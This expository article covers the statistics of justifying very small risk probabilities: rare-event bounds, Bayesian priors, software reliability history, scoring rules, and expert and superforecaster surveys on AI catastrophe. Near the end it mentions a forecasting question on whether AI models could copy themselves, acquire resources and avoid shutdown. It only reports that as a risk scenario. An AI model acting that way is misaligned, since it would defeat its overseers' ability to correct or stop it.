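# Justifying very small probabilities: why a forecast of one in 100,000 is hard to support, and the scenario analysis it takes

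## What a claim of one in 100,000 says

In risk analysis, a very small probability is, roughly, a chance of one in 10,000 or less that a stated event will happen over a stated period and under stated conditions. Safety regulators have long worked with such numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites limits of one in a billion per flight-hour in American aviation and between one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant-year in British nuclear power. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now face similar questions about how likely a given system is to cause a disaster and whether that likelihood is low enough to go ahead.

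One in 100,000, or 0.001%, is typical of the answers people hope for. It is hard to support because almost nobody has watched anything for long enough to count events that rare. A more basic problem is that nobody could check, or even disagree with, the sentence "the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in 100,000" as it stands, because it leaves out four things.

### Event, exposure, system, conditions

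The first part of a probability claim is the event it refers to. People in the AI industry trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The article gives the estimate of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, as 99.99%, and quotes Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Much of that gap is surely real disagreement about the future, but some of it may come from the two men answering different questions, and nobody can work out how much without their definitions.

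The next part of the claim is the period, or more generally the exposure, which is the amount of time or use, or the number of trials, over which the event could happen. One in 100,000 per year, per flight and per conversation with a chatbot are very different claims.

The forecaster also has to say which system or population the claim covers. If each of a country's 50 nuclear plants independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of an accident each year, the country's yearly chance of at least one accident is about one in 2,000. Likewise, a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000 sounds negligible to each person who bears it, but it amounts to 700 deaths a year in a country of 70 million. For AI, the claim might cover one model, all of one company's models, or every modified copy that other people run on their own machines.

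Finally, the claim applies only under certain conditions. If a developer tests a model with its safety filters on, the claim doesn't cover someone who steals the model and runs it without the filters, unless the claim explicitly includes theft.

### Converting one unit into another

Suppose the chance of the event is *p* in each unit of exposure (each year, say), the same every time, and independent from one unit to the next. The chance of getting through one unit safely is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one event is

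1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which is very nearly *n* × *p* as long as that product is small. At one in 100,000 a year, 75 years (about a lifetime) gives 0.075%, or one in 1,300.

If the same figure applies to each deployment of an AI system, and there are 1,000 deployments a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% in a single year, 9.5% in ten years and 53% in 75 years. A reader who takes "one in 100,000" to mean the risk per year would underestimate the annual risk by a factor of about a thousand.

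Independence is a strong assumption. A thousand deployments of the same model share its flaws, so a single condition, called a common cause, could make many of them fail together. In the extreme case, either all of them fail or none does. The yearly chance of a disaster is then one in 100,000, but the disaster would be a thousand times as widespread. The chance can't exceed *n* × *p* however the failures depend on each other, so the true yearly figure lies between one in 100,000 and one in 100. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the deployments fail.

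Dividing the total probability over several years by the number of years gives roughly the average yearly chance when the total is small. When the total is large, division gives too low a figure. For example, a 62% chance over 24.5 years is equivalent to 3.9% a year, but division gives 2.5%.

### A count of cases and a degree of belief

A manufacturer who has tested ten million fuses and found a hundred bad ones can quote a failure rate of one in 100,000 and show the records. This is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. It describes a long series of cases, and a second laboratory could repeat the count.

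No such series exists for the arrival of AI systems more capable than people, which will happen at most once. A probability for what follows is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly someone expects one particular future. Some of these beliefs can still be better than others. Forecasters judge them by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about a tenth of the events to which a forecaster gave 10% should come true. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be called well or badly calibrated on its own.

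People disagree about how much base rates can help with forecasts about AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reviews the comparison sets that people have proposed (extinct animal species, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths) and argues that none of them bears on the central unknowns: whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected comparison sets to use as base rates for AI. He grants that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented", but notes that on some accounts such sets are still the best place to start a forecast. That is reasonable for ordinary forecasting, where a loose analogy may help someone choose between 1% and 10%. A loose analogy can't support a forecast of one in 100,000, though, because swapping it for another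 can easily change the estimate by more than one in 100,000.

The other way to reach a number is to break the event into steps. A scenario is a specified chain of events that leads from a first cause to a defined harm, and some of its links may be common enough to have their own records even if the whole chain has never happened. Engineers in older industries largely work this way, and they compare the result with a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity is not allowed or needs further safeguards. AI companies have mostly avoided that comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that the limits companies had set were based on what a model can do, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* this was still the usual practice in 2026. A capability limit can be set without estimating a probability, unlike a claim that the risk is below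 one in 100,000.

### The same panel at 0.08% and at 62%

Two surveys from 2026 suggest how much the four parts can change an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists chosen for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) between 19 May and 10 June. One question was about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years.

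The institute asked for this forecast under different assumptions about AI progress. In its "slow progress" scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of the catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a more than twelvefold difference. In its headline, the institute describes a roughly fivefold increase, which fits its figures for 2050 (1% and 5%) and 2100 (2% and 10%) but not for 2030.

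The median expert's answer of 0.08%, which assumes slow progress, covers only about four and a half years, from the survey to the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is 0.018% a year, or one in 5,600, which is about 18 times one in 100,000. (If respondents took "by 2030" to mean before that year began, the yearly figure is higher, about one in 4,400.) To match one in 100,000 a year, the median expert would have had to answer 0.0045%. With no condition on progress, the median was 0.3% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

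Spreading a total risk evenly over the years assumes that the annual risk stays constant, which is probably a poor assumption for AI. Multiplying a one-year estimate to get a lifetime figure makes the same assumption. The institute also runs a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast the same kind of catastrophe. In September 2026 their median forecast was 0.01% within twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. This implies a risk of about 0.14% a year after the first twelve months, fourteen times the first-year figure.

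Conditions also need to be read in full. A critic of an earlier wave complained in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the slowest scenario was already "extremely aggressive" about what AI would be able to do by 2030. "Merely a capable assistant" sounds modest, but a reader who took "slow" to mean that AI stalls could be applying the 0.08% to a scenario the experts never considered.

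The forecast also depends on how the event is defined. The same panel considered a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The fair comparison for the experts' 62% is their unconditional figure of 2% for the larger catastrophe by 2050, because the 0.08% figure differs in date and conditions as well as in the size of the harm. The gap between 62% and 2%, a factor of about thirty, comes from the definition of the event.

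### A lower bar for catastrophe

The second survey used a different method and produced far higher probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see what the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. In this one, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. For each AI risk within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. Assuming "business as usual", with no additional AI-specific safeguards, the experts on average gave catastrophic harm a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.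 The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the full table of definitions, which covers ten areas of harm, including a "global loss of privacy". Experts were to go by the worst-affected area. The question asked how likely a given risk was to cause each level of harm over five years, and the harm did not have to come from a single event. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion without anything that most people would call a catastrophe. Not all of that crime involves AI, but an expert who added up losses in this way would have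 been within the rules.

Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as expert belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and they note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The threshold can't fully explain the gap between the tournament and Delphi figures, because the Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute quotes medians. Adding up the 24 risks would not give a valid total either, because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains.

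The estimate for dangerous capabilities also fell, from 21.5% to 12%, when the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept that description short and accept that experts may have pictured different policies, so the 12% does not correspond to any particular set of safeguards.

| Source | Event | Conditions | Stated figure | Average yearly chance | Multiple of one in 100,000 a year |
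|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of humanity | Slow progress | 0.08% by 2030 | 1 in 5,600 | 18 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Same | None | 0.3% by 2030 | 1 in 1,500 | 67 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Same | Rapid progress | 1% by 2030 | 1 in 450 | 220 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion | None stated | 62% by 2050 | 1 in 26 | 3,900 |
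| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | Pragmatic mitigations | 12% over five years | 1 in 40 | 2,500 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Same | Business as usual | 21.5% over five years | 1 in 21 | 4,700 |

Summaries rarely keep definitions like these intact. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its account of the Delphi study with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", and mentioned the alternative of $100 billion in losses only further down. A draft American bill described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* uses a different threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

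None of these surveys proves that one in 100,000 is wrong for a particular system, because a panel's beliefs about AI worldwide are weak evidence about one company's next model. But anyone who asserts the figure needs to state the event, the exposure, the system and the conditions, and then do the harder work of showing where the number comes from. It could come from a long enough record of experience, from forecasters whose accuracy at probabilities that small has been checked, or from scenarios with evidence for each step and some reason to think that no important scenario is missing. They also need to show that a serious mistake in the analysis is unlikely enough not to undermine the figure.

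## What event-free records and forecasting scores can show

The simplest evidence that a disaster is unlikely is that it hasn't happened yet. The strength of this evidence depends on how many times the disaster could have happened.

### The rule of three

Suppose again that every trial, such as a flight or a plant-year, carries the same independent chance *p* of the event. The chance of *n* trials without the event, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, shrinks as *p* grows, so a long quiet record counts against large values of *p*. Statisticians usually reject any value that would have given so quiet a record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

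(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 event-free trials, the bound is about one in 333. A bound of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 event-free trials, or about 460,000 at 99% confidence.

A country with 50 nuclear plants would need 6,000 years to collect 300,000 plant-years. A busy chatbot might have 300,000 conversations in a day, but that record would only support a claim about the risk per conversation. Dividing a record into smaller units doesn't lower the bound on the yearly rate. One year without an event gives an upper bound of about three events a year, whether the analyst divides it into 365 days or 100 million conversations.

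The test is also hard to pass. If the true chance is exactly one in 100,000 per trial, there is a 95% chance of at least one event in 300,000 trials. Even a system ten times safer than claimed has only a 74% chance of completing those trials without an event. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 trials.

### Adding a prior

The upper bound is not a best estimate of *p*. To get one, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about *p* before seeing the data, and then updates it. The usual choice here is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each event-free trial adds one to *b*, so after *n* of them the mean is

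*a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

The uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1) treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 event-free trials, it gives a mean for *p* of one in 1,002. The Jeffreys prior (*a* = *b* = ½), another standard choice for people who claim to know little, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and gives a mean of one in 2,002 after the same trials. So two analysts who both claim to know little, and who have seen the same data, can differ by a factor of two.

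They differ much more on whether the risk is below one in 100,000. The table adds a third analyst, who starts out optimistic, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 99,999.

| Prior | Mean before any trials | Mean after 1,000 event-free trials | Belief that *p* is below 1 in 100,000, before | The same belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,002 | 0.001% | 1% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,002 | 0.2% | 11% |
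| Optimistic | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 101,000 | 63% | 64% |

The optimist's estimate is close to the figure a developer would like to publish, but it comes almost entirely from the prior rather than from the thousand trials. Anyone who reports such a figure therefore needs to defend the prior.

### When the record stops applying

All of this assumes the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Software testers try to ensure this with an operational profile, which describes the inputs a program will receive in use and how often it will receive each one. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), testers must generate each test case with the same probability it has in real operation. An event-free record among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a determined attacker chooses the inputs.

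Repetition can also make a record look longer than it is. If a tester runs 300 different cases a thousand times each, and the program responds identically to each repeat of a case, the 300,000 passes count as only 300 trials and the bound is one in 100. Salako and Zhao (2022) analysed the case of a nuclear plant's protection system in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They concluded that assuming independent, identically distributed tests can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test. They instead build the assessor's doubts about the assumption into the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound.

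The bound also stops applying when the system changes. Retraining an AI model or connecting it to new tools makes it a different system. The old system's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that someone can show that both fail in the same ways and equally rarely.

Past records also become less reliable when conditions change. Goodwin and Wright point out in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that comparison cases come only from the past and will usually not include very rare events. Even plentiful data can mislead an analyst who extrapolates with the wrong formula. They cite Nassim Taleb's example of financial models, many of which assume that changes in stock prices follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, a crash like Black Monday in 1987 should happen only once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.

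### Two papers from 1993

Engineers had this argument about software decades ago, over much smaller probabilities. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, recalls that in the 1980s his colleague Bev Littlewood began asking how Airbus could claim to have met a safety requirement for airliners that pilots fly through computers. The requirement allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight.

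Software fails when some combination of inputs reaches a mistake in its design, not because it wears out. Engineers can't reliably find such mistakes by overloading the program, as they might overload a beam, so they have to run it and wait for a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long the wait would be. If the requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years for a single copy on test. With 10,000 copies the average wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

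They then considered two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the five other programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

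The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail together is about three in a trillion per run, or roughly one in 93 million per hour at one run a second. If they don't fail independently, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

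More testing can't justify the assumption that two versions fail independently when the failure rates that matter are so low. If the versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably never see it happen. They might then conclude that the versions are independent, multiply their failure probabilities, and get a figure hundreds of times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. They started from a prior that represents near-total ignorance of the failure rate. After a failure-free period *t*₀, the chance of surviving a further period *t* is then

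*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To expect an even chance of it lasting a billion hours, the observer must already have watched it run for a billion hours without failing. To expect an even chance of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe the program has that chance before the test begins.

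Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other evidence could justify such a strong belief. A company may have used the same development method successfully before, but even after ten successes in ten projects, a uniform prior leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next project falls short. Mathematical proofs may contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its environment, which may not match the real ones. Repairs can introduce new faults, and there is no limit to how much worse they can make the program. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would help, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed.

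Neither paper shows that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Operators could know this because they had run very many copies in real use, but such reliability is difficult to establish beforehand. One response is to design the rest of the system so that nobody has to rely on such a low failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

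### Credit for safe operation

One in 100,000 is far easier to support than one in a billion. If the claim is per hour and the event is a failure that engineers can observe and survive, 100 copies running for about four months without failure would support it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument and complained that people kept wrongly crediting them with a universal limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000 per demand. The probability an assessor can support depends on the system and on how much evidence is practical to collect.

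They also acknowledged that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. More of the doubt was now about the test equipment, including the "oracle" that checks whether each output is correct. If the oracle misses a certain kind of failure, a billion tests will miss it too. They thought the basic message still held and that some requirements had become even harder to verify. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of one in ten million per demand, whereas the system for a proposed newer reactor design needed one in a billion.

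Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* also accepts that testing before release can't produce a low enough bound for avionics. Some later work therefore examines how much safe operation should raise confidence in a system already in use. Strigini imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of at most one in ten million flights, while the other 10% have a rate of one in 100. Because of the bad models, the risk of an accident on a new model's first flight is about one in 1,000. Safe flights are then strong evidence that the model is a good one, because a bad model would probably have crashed. By Bayes' rule, after 1,000 safe flights the risk on the next one falls to about one in seven million.

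That large improvement depends on the bad models having a high accident rate. If their rate is one in 10,000, the initial risk is one in 100,000, and 1,000 safe flights reduce it by less than a tenth. It takes much more operating experience to distinguish a fairly safe system from an extremely safe one than to identify a very unsafe one.

Developers can still use this kind of evidence to decide how fast to expand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages and predicts safe operation only over a limited future period. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives a rough idea of why this can work. If the next stage involves only a hundredth as much driving as the fleet has already completed safely, the chance of getting through it without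 a failure is 99%, even for an observer who began with no knowledge of the cars' reliability. The 2026 paper also cites methods for carrying evidence over from one software version to the next, if the assessor has reason to think the change was an improvement.

Staged deployment suits accidents that a company can survive and learn from. When the risk is a catastrophe that would prevent any later stage, the early stages expose people to that risk before anyone has ruled it out. Near misses may provide some data, since they are more common than disasters.

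### A forecaster's record in place of data

Nobody can run 300,000 trials of an AI catastrophe, so a forecast of one in 100,000 might rest instead on the forecaster's record on other questions. Suppose a forecaster has often answered "one in 100,000", and an auditor wants to rule out a true rate of one in 10,000. By the rule of three, the auditor needs about 30,000 independent resolved questions without a single event. Even that would rule out only errors of tenfold or more. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would also have a 26% chance of failing the audit, which is the chance that at least one of the 30,000 events happens.

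Goodwin and Wright point out that rare events, by definition, supply very little data for measuring calibration. They also give an example where such data isn't needed. A draw in the British national lottery had 13,983,816 possible sets of numbers, and anyone who knows how the draw works can give a perfectly calibrated probability for each set, whatever their forecasting record.

An excellent overall score doesn't help much either, because the usual scoring rules barely penalise errors among very small probabilities. The commonest is the Brier score. In its one-outcome form, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the average cost of the error is

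(*f* − *p*)²

Under the Brier score, misstating a probability adds the square of the error to a forecaster's expected penalty. Saying one in 1,000 when the truth is one in 100,000 adds 0.00099², or about 0.000001. Saying 60% when the truth is 70% adds 0.01. A forecaster could make the hundredfold error on 10,000 questions and receive about the same total penalty as someone who was ten percentage points off on one.

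The logarithmic score is harsher. It penalises a forecaster by the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, in units called nats. The average cost of saying *f* when the truth is *p* is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who says one in 1,000 when the truth is one in 100,000 incurs an average penalty of about 0.00094 nats. If the truth is one in 1,000 and the forecaster says one in 100,000, the average penalty is about 0.0036 nats. Someone worried about disasters should care most about this second error, but the penalty comes only when the event happens. In the other 999 cases out of 1,000, the forecaster who understated the risk scores slightly better than one who gave the true probability. Over 380 such questions, there is a 68% chance that no event happens and the forecaster who understated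 the risk scores better overall.

### What the geopolitical tournaments found

There is good evidence that skilled forecasters can make fine distinctions between low probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested the common view that the detail in numerical forecasts of world politics is arbitrary. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

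Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts to see how much accuracy was lost. In one version, they divided the 0 to 100% scale into seven equal bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. If the precision of the original forecasts had been false, rounding should not have reduced their accuracy. They treated the 380 questions as their sample, rather than the 888,328 forecasts, because forecasts on the same question tend to rise and fall together.

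Rounding worsened the superforecasters' Brier scores most at the extremes. In the lowest bin, from 0 to 14%, scores worsened by 86% on average and by 32% at the median, compared with an average of 1.8% in the middle bin. Friedman later said in the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* that "forecasters achieved their highest returns to precision when describing very small probabilities". He said they could reliably distinguish, for example, 5% from 2%.

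The result was less clear for forecasters as a whole. Rounding their lowest forecasts worsened the average Brier score by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. Under logarithmic scoring, rounding improved both the average and the median. The benefit of precise low forecasts came mainly from the best forecasters.

These results seriously challenge the view that small subjective probabilities are meaningless, but they concern probabilities much larger than one in 100,000. The midpoint of the lowest bin is about 7%, so the test there was mostly whether a forecast of, say, 1% was more accurate than one of 7%. If 1% is correct, forecasting 7% adds 0.0038 to the Brier score on average, nearly 4,000 times as much as confusing one in 1,000 with one in 100,000 does. For the logarithmic scores, the researchers had to replace every forecast of 0 with 1%, since a wrong forecast of 0 would have meant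 an infinite penalty. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bins across the whole scale, each roughly nine percentage points wide.

The volunteers also made their forecasts only 76 days, on average, before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their data can't show how accurate forecasts are over several years. The tournament gives good reason to prefer a superforecaster's 2% to a vague "unlikely". But one in 100,000 is 2,000 times smaller than 2%, and 380 questions can't show whether the same skill extends to probabilities that small.

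### Experts who never find out

A specialist may do better than a generalist, but the evidence on expert judgement is mixed. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) reviewed decades of research in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. Some studies found good calibration among weather forecasters, bridge players and people predicting interest rates, while others found poor calibration among clinical psychologists and judges of maize. The reviewers attribute much of the difference to "learnability", meaning whether the work gives experts enough relevant data and feedback to improve.

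American weather forecasters have almost ideal conditions for estimating probabilities. They have abundant data and statistical models, they practise quantifying their uncertainty, and they soon find out whether it rained. For some kinds of weather, their subjective forecasts were more accurate than those from the available statistical techniques. But feedback alone isn't enough to make people well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet Willem Wagenaar and Gideon Keren found them no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands come up. The researchers suggested that the dealers had no reason to pay attention.

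Someone who estimates the chance of an unprecedented disaster gets hardly any feedback, and that feedback can mislead. Wright and colleagues describe a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly, serves them badly and then gets the bad tips he predicted. In safety work, if an engineer predicts an accident and the company fixes the fault, nobody learns whether the accident would have happened. Ten years without an accident would also do little to support an engineer's estimate of one in 100,000 a year, because such a record would be very likely even if the risk were one in 1,000 a year. Goodwin and Wright add that people may treat the probability of an event that has never happened as practically zero because they have no example to recall.

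Specialist knowledge may therefore help less with these numbers than one would expect. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public on judgements of risk, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. They say that experts who can't learn from outcomes can only make their judgements coherent, or consistent with the laws of probability. For example, the chance that two things both happen must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

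Analysts often make forecasts coherent by asking experts about the parts of a problem and combining the answers mathematically. In one experiment that the reviewers describe, forecasts built this way were no better calibrated than those people made in a single step. Any consistent bias in the parts also carries through to the combined figure. An analyst who breaks a catastrophe into steps therefore still needs evidence for each step.

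## How the way of asking changes experts' answers

When analysts have neither a long record of past events to count nor a forecaster who has proved accurate at such small probabilities, they usually ask experts for the probability directly. A structured procedure for doing this is called an elicitation. When the probability is very small, changes in the procedure that shouldn't matter can alter the answers enormously.

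### Zero, or far too much

Morris (2023) describes two opposite errors in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. People usually ignore very unlikely events and treat their probability as 0%, but when asked to think about one, they tend to give it too much weight. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the physicist associated with the idea that measuring a thing disturbs it.

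Both errors can occur in the same panel, and the combined estimate then depends heavily on whether the analyst takes the median or the mean. Suppose 100 experts all privately believe the chance is about one in 100,000. If 60 round it to 0 and the other 40 say 1%, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4%, about 400 times what the experts believe.

Stan Pinsent, who commented on Morris's post, suspected that people overstate tiny probabilities much more often than they understate them. One in 100,000 already feels like the bottom of the scale, so someone who really believes one in 100 million may well say one in 100,000. He thought medians would give some protection against this. Morris mentions that some advocates of the precautionary principle take a more cautious view. They argue that if forecasters can't tell those two probabilities apart, society should treat a forecast of one in 100 million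 as if it were one in 100,000. By the same argument, if experts can't tell one in 100,000 from one in 1,000, a cautious regulator would have to assume one in 1,000.

Some question formats make a tiny answer awkward to give. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, each expert had to divide 100 points, so a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic harm would have been worth a thousandth of a point. An expert who used only whole points would have had to choose between 0 and 1%.

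### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in nuclear, biological, climate or general extinction risks. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about human extinction is common.

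Participants made their own forecasts on a long list of questions, wrote explanations, and revised both over four stages as they argued in teams. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, so on long-range questions the institute also paid people for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

One question was about AI causing human extinction, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The last column of the table shows each group's risk by 2100 spread evenly over the years from the end of the tournament.

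| Group | Median by 2030 | Median by 2050 | Median by 2100 | Average yearly chance to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 1 in 21,000 |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% | 1 in 3,900 |

For extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. (People sometimes quote these two figures as the risk from AI alone.)

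The superforecasters' median in this table of 0.0001% by 2030, or about one in eight million a year, is below one in 100,000. But their medians for later dates imply about one in 67,000 a year between 2030 and 2050, and one in 14,000 a year after that. The increase may reflect a belief that AI would take decades to become dangerous. They made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

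Some participants may also have had a different event in mind. Vasco Grilo, another reader of Morris's post, guessed that many forecasters were estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99% of the population. A 99% loss would leave about 80 million people alive. Leaving fewer than 5,000 would take a loss of 99.99994%, which he thought much less likely.

### The disagreement behind the medians

Individual answers varied far more than the medians suggest. Some superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0. Among the other superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' answers lay between about one in 1,000 and near certainty, with two outliers far below. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' answers differed by a factor of about ten billion.

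This is easy to miss because the medians looked fairly stable. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around each group's median was only two to five times the lower end. That interval shows how much the median might change if the organisers had drawn another sample of similar people, not how far apart the forecasters were or how unsure each of them was. If many people give round numbers near the middle, the interval can be narrow even when other forecasts are extreme.

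Months of argument hardly narrowed the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others. The format may be part of the reason. A reader commenting on the announcement put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and one participant recalled that people were losing energy by the time the two groups met. Others complained of careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

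The institute therefore tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the result in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger thought that after 50 to 100 hours each, the participants largely understood each other's arguments, but their forecasts had barely changed. The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups' forecasts closer together. They expected the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

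One of these questions was whether an independent evaluator would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If one sceptic held both beliefs, this path alone would contribute 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, to their total risk by 2100. They would have trouble defending a total of one in 100,000 without revising one of those two answers.

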